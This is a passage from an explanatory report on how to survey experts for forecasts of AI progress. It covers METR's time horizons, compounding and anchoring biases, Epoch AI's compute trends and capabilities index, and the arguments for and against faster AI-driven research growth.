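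METR's doubling time could still be a good anchor even if time horizons are shorter on messy work. If internal time horizons were 33 times shorter but also doubled every 4 months, they would be 20 months behind. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than such projections implied. Four months is a very short period for comparing growth rates, since even METR's trend would produce only about one doubling. Still, the claim is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and further internal data could test it fairly soon.

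### What to show the experts

All the past time horizons shown to experts should come from one task set, which the organisers should name in the question. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on METR's first task set and 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1. An expert who compared the old figure for GPT-5 with a new figure for a later model would count an extra 0.6 doublings that came only from the change of task set, or about two and a half months of progress at the pace of the running example. For forecasts that run to the end of 2027, the task set with the longer tasks is the better choice, because the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are too short to measure the best systems well.

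If METR changes its tasks again before the forecast date, the organisers will need a rule for scoring the answers. They could promise to use the task set named in the question if METR still reports results for it, and otherwise to convert the new figures using models that METR has measured on both sets. The conversion would not be exact, since the estimated time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell between task sets while GPT-5's rose.

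The 50% time horizon is the better default, even though the 80% horizon looks more relevant to anyone who wants to rely on an AI system. METR derives both from the same two-parameter curve, so showing both trends would look like two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Better results on very long tasks can even lower a system's 80% horizon, because they flatten the whole curve. Moss argues that METR's 80% figures are wrong by about a factor of ten. A survey that asks about the 80% horizon, as LEAP did, should still show past levels at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the doubling time needs less adjustment than the level.

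The organisers should show at least two windows, because no single one is clearly right. The long window contains more models, while the recent one reflects how companies train AI systems now. A short text could accompany the graph and the table of past values:

METR estimates the length of tasks that the best AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. This length doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for models released since 2023. In November 2026, it revised this to about 3.6 months using longer tasks.

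The text gives three doubling times but no projected levels, so experts have to decide which of the doubling times, if any, will continue. Telling them that 5 hours "would become 50" would give them a specific number to agree with.

### Anchoring and the order of questions

People who start from a number tend to stay too close to it, even when it has nothing to do with the question. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

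In another experiment, closer to compounding, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Those who saw the series starting with 8 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw it starting with 1 gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320, so the median answers were about four and six doublings too low. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the low estimates to students multiplying the first few numbers and then not adjusting the result upward enough.

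An expert asked for a future time horizon may do something similar, starting from today's 5 hours and moving up until the answer feels large enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, found that people tend to stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible. An expert who finds anything from 15 to 60 hours plausible would then answer 15. Asking about the doubling time avoids this particular problem, because the expert would naturally start from a past growth rate instead of the present level.

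Experienced professionals are also subject to anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale asked estate agents to value a house after visiting it and reading a detailed description. The agents gave higher valuations when the description included a higher asking price, though few mentioned the asking price as an important consideration.

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a past doubling time is relevant evidence, so an expert who moves towards it may be reasoning well. But the expert may also give too much weight to whichever trend they consider first. Cotra's January forecast started from the long-run trend and rose only slightly to allow for faster recent growth. This looks like insufficient adjustment, although one forecast isn't enough to prove it.

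A small survey can ask experts for a doubling time twice. They first answer knowing only the definition of the time horizon and its present level, then see the past trends and may revise. The first answers show what the experts believed without help, though some will rest on a wrong memory of last year's level. The second answers benefit from the data, but some experts will stick to their first answer because they have already committed to it. The organisers should say which answers they report.

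With a larger panel, the organisers can measure the effect of the anchor. They could show a random half of the experts the 7-month trend first and the other half the 3.6-month trend, and let everyone see the other trend only after answering. The two anchors correspond to 1.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, a difference of 1.6. If the groups' median answers are 5 and 4 months respectively, or 2.4 and 3 doublings a year, they differ by 0.6, which is more than a third of the difference between the anchors. The resulting forecasts, 26 and 40 hours after a year, would differ only because of which trend each group saw first, and the published results should give both.

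## Using compute growth and capability indices as anchors

METR's doubling times describe what AI systems can do. Organisers may also want experts to forecast inputs, such as training compute and spending, or a broad index of test results. Epoch AI publishes trends for all of these. Compute and spending have grown exponentially, so experts who neglect compounding can misjudge their future growth. Projecting the index requires no compounding because it has risen linearly.

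### Growth in compute, spending and efficiency

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. If it grows tenfold in a year, developers can match last year's system with a tenth of the compute.

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Period | Range |
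|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5x | 5.2 months | Since 2020 | 4x to 6x (90%) |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 3.3x | 7 months | 2022 to January 2026 | 2.7x to 4.1x (90%) |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | 9 months | Since 2024 | — |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | 6.6 months | — | — |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 21 months | Since 2023 | — |
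| Algorithmic efficiency | about 10x | 3.6 months | Judgment from February 2026 | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Training compute is the firmest of these anchors. Epoch AI estimates how many operations were used to train each model, and its trend for the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Someone who expected compute to grow each year by 400% of its 2020 level would have predicted about a 24-fold rise, which is almost nine doublings too low. The growth rate has also been fairly stable. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a figure of 4x to 5x a year, and Epoch AI gives 4.4x a year for AI models since 2010. Epoch AI's current range is 4x to 6x a year, and its two ends are only 0.6 doublings apart after a year, whereas METR's published trends are up to 2.4 doublings apart.

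Organisers who show figures for installed capacity need to distinguish the total from quarterly sales. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate of the total, which is based on chip companies' financial disclosures and sales. Epoch AI expresses capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million. The newer 9-month figure describes only the chips sold each quarter. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of those chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace lasts, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. This may already be happening, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity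 had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Over three years, capacity would grow 35-fold with a 7-month doubling time and 16-fold with a 9-month one.

The dashboard gives no period or range for its estimate of growth in training costs. The estimate has risen since Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth equivalent to 2.8x a year. Both figures are far above the growth the XPT forecasters expected, although the forecasters were averaging over 26 years.

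Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Anson Ho, who gave the 10x estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes two ways to estimate it. Researchers can pick a level of performance and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. Few models reach any one level, so the results are noisy, and one estimate was 30,000x a year. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that relates compute, performance and time, but a wrong assumption about that relationship can make the estimate wrong. An earlier paper by Ho assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. A critic calculated that, without this assumption, growth might be as much as nine times slower.

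Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 analysis of what it costs to run benchmarks, uses openly available models to estimate about 3x a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x, for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached. Ho's figure, which Ho considers rough, covers all of training, including the later stages that turn a language model into a reasoning model.

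### Combining component rates

When a total is the product of several components, its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs:

g = g1 × g2 × g3

Taking base-2 logarithms turns this into a sum, so the doublings per year add up:

d = d1 + d2 + d3

When several sources of growth combine, their doublings per year add. A doubling time is the reciprocal of doublings per year, so the combined doubling time is always shorter than the shortest component doubling time.

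Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is the compute a developer using older methods would need to match a new system. The table combines growth in spending, hardware and efficiency to get the growth in effective compute.

| Component | Yearly factor | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5x | 1.81 | 6.6 months |
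| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | 0.58 | 21 months |
| Training compute (spending × hardware) | 5.2x | 2.38 | 5.0 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10x | 3.32 | 3.6 months |
| Effective compute (all three) | 52x | 5.70 | 2.1 months |

The product for training compute, 5.2x, is close to the 5x that Epoch AI measured directly. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the hardware trend begins in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. The figure for effective compute is much less certain. It could be anywhere from about 10x to about 260x a year, depending on which value in Ho's range for efficiency is used. Organisers should therefore show experts the compute and efficiency trends separately instead of a single figure for effective compute.

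The same arithmetic can check experts' answers. Suppose an expert expects yearly factors of 1.5 for hardware, 3.5 for spending and 3 for efficiency, and says effective compute will grow 8x a year. The factors multiply to 15.75x, which is almost one more doubling per year than the expert's answer and 2.9 more after three years. This expert has probably added the factors, since 1.5 + 3.5 + 3 = 8. Another might add the percentage increases, 50%, 250% and 200%, and answer 6x. Both mistakes resemble exponential growth bias, but the expert fails to compound across components rather than over time.

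But a mismatch can have other causes. An expert might list longer training runs as a fourth component, since Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by 1.4x a year. Longer runs cost more, so spending already includes them, and counting them again would raise the estimated annual growth of training compute from 5.2x to 7.3x. The components may also depend on each other. Ho cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If efficiency gains depend on scale, an expert who expects spending growth to slow should also lower their estimate of efficiency growth. Organisers should ask how the expert defined each component before they treat a mismatch as an error.

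AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gave a growth rate and a future level that closely agree. It projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25x a year, based on factors of 1.35 for better chips and 1.65 for higher production, which multiply to 2.23. Three years at 2.25x would take the stock from 10 million H100-equivalents to 114 million. The forecast for the end of 2027 was 100 million, less than 0.2 doublings lower, so the forecasters compounded correctly. Their rate was below Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3x and somewhat closer to the recent pace.

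### Why more compute is a different thing from more capability

An expert who knows the trends in compute might use them to forecast the time horizon, but in the running example this would produce large errors. Using the 2.1-month doubling time of effective compute, the expert would forecast that a horizon of 5 hours grows to 260 hours after a year, instead of 40. Using the 21-month doubling time of chip performance per dollar, the expert would forecast 7.5 hours. Both errors come from using the wrong growth rate, so an expert could make them even while compounding perfectly.

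Doubling compute doesn't necessarily double what a system can do, and capability may not even keep pace with compute. Ho observed in February 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Efficiency estimates don't establish how the two are related, because they measure how much compute would produce the same performance, not how much performance would improve with more compute.

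Test scores level off near 100% however fast compute grows, and scores near that limit give little information about a system's capability. In a simple model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems measures capability about five times as precisely as a score of 95%. Tracking AI progress for more than a couple of years therefore requires combining several tests.

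### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links tests of different difficulty through systems that have been tested on more than one. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at 1% on a mock version of a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath. The competition test thus connects GSM8K, an easy test, to the much harder FrontierMath.

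With dozens of benchmarks and many more AI systems, Epoch AI estimates all the connections at once. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a system's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the system's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply the benchmark separates systems of similar capability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, so release dates and training compute do not affect the index.

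The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant, which is 1.23 for the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles and 1.08 for the machine learning tasks in WeirdML.

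OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI calculated the 14-point rate by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, up to June 2026. The line passes through 165.8 in mid-September, when GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166. It reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

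The next table shows a system that gains exactly 14 points a year. The two benchmark rows come from Epoch AI's formula. The last row uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *FAQ*, that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

| Measure | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 136 | 150 | 164 | 178 |
| ARC-AGI score | 12% | 72% | 98% | 99.9% |
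| WeirdML score | 32% | 59% | 82% | 93% |
| Time horizon, as a multiple of the start | 1x | 7x | 48x | about 340x |

The same progress appears as a straight line on the index, an S-shaped curve on a benchmark and an exponential curve when measured as a time horizon in hours. The horizon's implied doubling time is 4.3 months, which matches METR's January estimate for models released since 2023.

A doubling time for the index itself would be meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. At 14 points a year, going from 150 to 300 would take 10.7 years. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, every comparison between models would be the same, but doubling from 50 to 100 would take only 3.6 years. Organisers should therefore ask experts for points per year. An expert who converts 14 points into 9.3% growth and compounds it for five years will overestimate the index,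 answering 234 when the trend leads to 220.

### Lewis's argument about scales

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability* and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals.

Lewis first considers what kind of scale people need to call progress steady or exponential. Calling it steady requires a unit that represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Calling a system "twice as capable" also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has and Celsius lacks. Test scores support much weaker conclusions. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but hardly 50% better.

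The ECI is more sophisticated, but Lewis points out that the intervals between its scores come from the S-shaped curve in its formula. Epoch AI assumes that this curve has the same shape for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. A different curve can fit the data about equally well while spacing the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since the overall trend would look much the same, and worries more about changes in the benchmarks. Those released since 2024 separate similar systems about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test the mathematics and coding that reasoning models are good at. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the tests, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

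Lewis argues that time horizons can't be proportional to capability, even though they have a true zero and 10 hours is twice as long as 5. If they were, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the time horizon, would have added more capability than the entire previous history of AI. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An AI system that improved by equal steps of difficulty would then show exponential growth in its time horizon, and that growth would reflect how long people take on harder tasks rather than how fast AI improves.

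If Lewis is right, experts who describe progress differently may still make the same forecast. One may expect "steady" progress and another "exponential" progress, but both may predict a 40-hour time horizon a year from now, so it would be a mistake to call the first expert biased.

The best reply is to tie each forecast to a measured quantity, such as METR's time horizon. If the horizon is 5 hours now and doubles every 4 months, it will be 40 hours in 12 months. An expert who accepts those figures but answers 20 hours has made an arithmetic error, whether or not 40 hours represents eight times the capability of 5. Lewis's own advice is similarly to break broad questions into specific ones and argue about those "in their native currency".

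Policymakers usually care about what AI will do to jobs or security, and a correct forecast of METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's index (the ECI) doesn't settle that. This reply also works only if the measurement stays fixed. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly change the scores of old models, and it may revise the two reference points. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026. A question about the ECI should therefore name the version and ask how far the best system will be above GPT-5, so that a shift of the whole scale doesn't affect which forecasts are correct.

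### Which forecasts can show the bias

Exponential growth bias is well defined when a quantity has a true zero and the expert accepts, or has stated, a growth factor for the period. Training compute, training cost, installed capacity, company revenue and METR's time horizon, expressed in hours, all have a true zero. For any of these, organisers can compound the expert's own growth rate and compare the result with the level the expert gave.

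Effective compute also has a true zero, so organisers can check whether an expert's component rates match the total. They will struggle to tell whether the forecast was right, because estimates of past efficiency growth already range from 2x to 50x or more a year.

Exponential growth bias doesn't apply to forecasts of the ECI, because the index's trend adds points instead of compounding. Someone who forecasts 160 for a date when the trend reaches 170 may expect a slower rise or be starting from an outdated score, but the error can't come from a failure to compound. The bias doesn't apply to percentage scores either, because they have a ceiling. If the question is simply how much more capable AI will be, there is no correct number to compare the answer with.

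## Asking whether the rate itself will change

Organisers who ask for a single doubling time may be assuming that growth is exponential when they should be testing it. Experts who used to project straight lines could then extend exponential curves just as uncritically. The question recommended above largely avoids this problem because it asks for an average pace over only 12 months, but an average over several years can hide a large expected change in pace.

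Experts have put too much trust in an exponential trend before. Those surveyed for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gave a combined probability of more than 75% that the growth in training compute measured by Amodei and Hernandez in 2018 would continue for ten years. At the time, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Epoch AI puts the doubling time since 2020 at 5.2 months, which would give 23 doublings over ten years instead of 34. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups chose which models to count, but compute for the largest training runs has clearly not kept growing at the earlier pace.

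### A doubling time for each period

A rate path gives a separate doubling time for each successive period. The total number of doublings is the sum of each period's length divided by its doubling time:

N = t1/T1 + t2/T2 + …

where t1 and t2 are the lengths of the periods and T1 and T2 their doubling times. The final level is L0 × 2^N.

In the running example, suppose an expert expects the time horizon to double every 4 months in the first year and every 8 months in the second. That makes 12/4 + 12/8 = 4.5 doublings, which would take the time horizon from 5 hours to about 113 hours. If it doubled every 4 months for both years, it would reach 320 hours.

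| Doubling time in year one | Doubling time in year two | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 hours | 113 hours |
| 8 months | 4 months | 14 hours | 113 hours |
| 4 months | 2 months | 40 hours | 2,560 hours |

If the doubling time is 4 months in one year and 8 months in the other, the order of the years doesn't affect the final level but makes a big difference halfway. Using the simple average of 6 months understates growth, giving four doublings in two years and a final level of only 80 hours. The correct average is 24/4.5, or 5.3 months, because more doublings take place in the faster year.

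A change of pace also changes when a milestone is reached. At the steady pace, the time horizon doubles five times and reaches 160 hours after 20 months. If the pace slows after the first year, so that the last two doublings take 8 months each, it reaches 160 hours after 28 months.

Some experts will find it hard to name a doubling time for a year that far away. Organisers can instead ask for the current doubling time, the probability that it will change by a given date, and the likely size of the change. For example, an expert might be sure of a 4-month doubling time for the first year, but give a 50% chance that it stays at 4 months in the second, a 30% chance that it lengthens to 8 and a 20% chance that it shortens to 2. These paths lead to 320, 113 and 2,560 hours respectively. The median forecast is 320 hours, but the probability-weighted average is 706, and the least likely path contributes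 512 of those hours. Organisers should therefore publish the separate paths or the median, not the average.

### A pilot survey about acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that asked for the probability of a three-fold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The respondents were ten superforecasters and eight people METR calls experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress.

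The question concerned effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. METR assumed that developers using the earlier model's algorithms would have about three months to adapt to the larger compute budget. Under the definition, an imaginary panel of experts compares models of very different ability by judging their economic value.

A three-fold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This triples the number of doublings per year, which is a much bigger change than tripling the yearly growth factor. If growth had been tenfold a year, it would have to become 1,000-fold a year. A participant who pictured a rise from tenfold to 30-fold would have been thinking of only about a 1.5-fold acceleration. However, the comparison was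 with the average for 2018 to 2024, so anyone who thought progress had already sped up by 2025 needed to expect a smaller further change.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

When forecasting on the assumption that AI succeeded on month-long projects, the superforecasters more than doubled their median, but the experts hardly changed theirs, perhaps because they already expected this success. Neither group thought that beating humans on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would be very informative, since many participants already expected that by 2027. The experts reacted more strongly to the condition that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a three-fold acceleration more likely than not, while some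 superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups considered an acceleration in physical compute unlikely and thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

The medians are too unreliable to use as probabilities of acceleration. With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can shift it. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general. On several questions, the participants disagreed by orders of magnitude. They may also have been forecasting different events, because the experts generally took a three-fold acceleration to imply AI that matches humans across most kinds of work, while the superforecasters were split. The conditions are the part most worth copying because they show which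 evidence would change a forecaster's mind.

Asking experts what level AI will reach can't show whether they expect the rate of progress to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey from late 2025 that was also meant to cover AI's effect on its own development. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, years earlier than forecast. The two forecast scores don't show whether the experts expected progress to slow down or misjudged how fast it already was.

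### The case for faster growth

The most direct evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main public result concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

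The true uncertainty is larger because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

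If each point on the index corresponds to a fixed fraction of a doubling, as in Epoch AI's rule of thumb for its own index, progress 1.9 times as fast would shorten a 4-month doubling time to 2.1 months. A 5-hour time horizon would then reach about 260 hours after a year instead of 40. But an expert who applied the factor of 1.9 to METR's latest time-horizon trend would count part of the acceleration twice, because that trend already includes models released since October 2025.

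Whether the faster pace will last depends on its cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. Outsiders can't check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

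Other evidence suggests that AI has become useful in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than it speeds up progress. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each had supplied half of earlier progress and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four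 to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary increase by now at roughly tenfold.

If AI keeps adding research labour at a growing rate, the acceleration could become self-reinforcing. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. But the same reasoning implies that progress would slow again if AI's contribution stopped growing, because each new discovery would still take more work than the last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the similar point that companies may need more automation just to maintain the current pace.

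According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, many people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because a system that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should also manage tasks lasting months. This would shorten the doubling time even if AI research did not speed up.

### A lasting change or a single jump

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist proposes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company scaled up reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may have had the same speed-up once, at different times. If so, Anthropic's speed-up gives little reason to expect the industry's best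 models to double their pace of improvement again.

Alternatively, one unusually good model may have lifted the scores without changing the trend much. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that it also fits a jump at the first Mythos model plus growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump alone could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but argues that it can't explain the scores of its unreleased models.

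A one-time jump in capability and a lasting change in the growth rate lead to different forecasts. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months and a breakthrough adds one extra doubling during the first year. The horizon grows from 5 hours to 80 in the first year and to 640 in the second. An expert who mistakes the breakthrough for a new trend will calculate a doubling time of 3 months from the first year and predict 1,280 hours for the second.

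Even people who habitually think in doubling times find it hard to predict changes in pace. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The case for slower growth

The most specific argument for a slowdown concerns RL. A company that uses 5% of its training compute for RL can increase that amount tenfold by moving compute from other parts of training. Once RL's share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it without more total training compute. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and dprkay suspects the share is already too high to double again. METR's November doubling time of about 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far, although the predicted period has another year left.

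*METR Time Horizons* also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computation while they work on a task. Companies can't keep increasing this computation quickly either, because they pay for it every time someone uses the model.

Money may become a limit in research too. Dprkay estimates from OpenAI's figures that AI use by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of spending doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, to $7,500 a day. Five more doublings would bring it to $240,000 a day. Even if the computation costs OpenAI a tenth of the list price, as dprkay assumes, such growth can't last long. For training, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts the limit around 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars.

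Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it is still very plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will limit progress. The findings at Anthropic count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster, but they don't rule out compute eventually capping progress at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more compute, however much AI helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers must manage ambiguous goals and often wait a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model.

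METR saw no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Most of the limits above would take effect later, so an expert can reasonably expect growth to speed up and then slow down. For example, an expert who expects doubling times of 3, 4 and 8 months in three successive years expects 8.5 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. If an organiser asked only for a single doubling time, this expert would seem to expect almost no change from the current 4 months.

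### Why early data fit several curves

Growth that is heading for a ceiling follows an S-curve, which looks exponential for most of the way up. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at level L is

r × (1 − L/K)

where K is the ceiling and r the growth rate far below it. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a time horizon of 100 hours still grows at 90% of the full rate. The rate falls to half only at 500 hours.

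The table compares four paths that start at 5 hours with a doubling time of about 4 months.

| Path | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 39 hours | 243 hours | 720 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | 34 hours | 153 hours | 532 hours |
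| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 52 hours | 2,075 hours | 19 million hours |

After a year, the highest and lowest figures are only 0.6 doublings apart. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, so nobody could tell the paths apart from one such measurement. Measuring more models would help, but a change would show up first in the latest points on the graph, which are also the noisiest. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* attributes this noise to the growing expense of building and checking long tasks.

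The last row of the table shows the problem with extrapolating an acceleration for too long. On that path, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months, so the trend has to break before then.

Researchers can test whether the growth rate has already changed. Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted held-back data. In three of the four measures, it detected the acceleration that came with reasoning models. This method can't reveal a ceiling that AI systems have not yet come near.

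An expert who expects a slowdown should have better evidence than a flattening benchmark. As Lewis points out, scores may be flattening only because they are nearing 100%.

### Asking for reasons

Since past data can't settle whether the rate will change, organisers also need to know why experts expect what they do. They could ask:

> 1. On average, how many months will each doubling of the 50% time horizon take in 2027, in 2028 and in 2029? Write "no growth" for any year in which you expect none.
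>
> 2. How likely is the doubling time in 2028 to be longer than 6 months? How likely is it to be shorter than 3 months?
>
> 3. What will make the doubling time change, or keep it the same? If you expect a change, say when it will begin and whether it will last or be a single jump.
>
> 4. What would you expect to see by the end of 2027 if you are right?

The third question also applies to experts who give the same doubling time for every year. A constant pace depends on continued growth in compute, spending and research labour, and an expert who has copied the past trend may not have thought about any of them. Asking for reasons only from experts who depart from the trend would encourage the others to stick to it.

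An expert's reason for expecting the rate to change is useful if it includes a cause and some idea of its timing and size. "No exponential lasts forever" is true but doesn't help anyone choose between doubling times of 4 and 8 months for 2028. Organisers can check a prediction that RL will take up half of training compute by mid-2027 and that the doubling time will then return to 7 months. The same standard applies to experts who expect an acceleration. They might predict that AI will outperform human researchers on month-long projects by a certain date, which was the condition that raised the superforecasters' median in the pilot.

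If an expert predicts 113 hours after two years, gives doubling times of 4 and then 8 months, and names a limit on compute, the expert has compounded correctly and has a reason for expecting growth to slow.

Experts who expect cost to limit AI progress need to know whether a success still counts if it was expensive. It does in METR's time horizon, but AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* requires the AI system to be at least as fast and cheap as a human. If the cost of long tasks rises steeply, the time horizon could keep doubling every 4 months under METR's definition but slow down under the stricter one, so the question has to specify the definition.

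## Checking that an expert's rates, levels and dates agree

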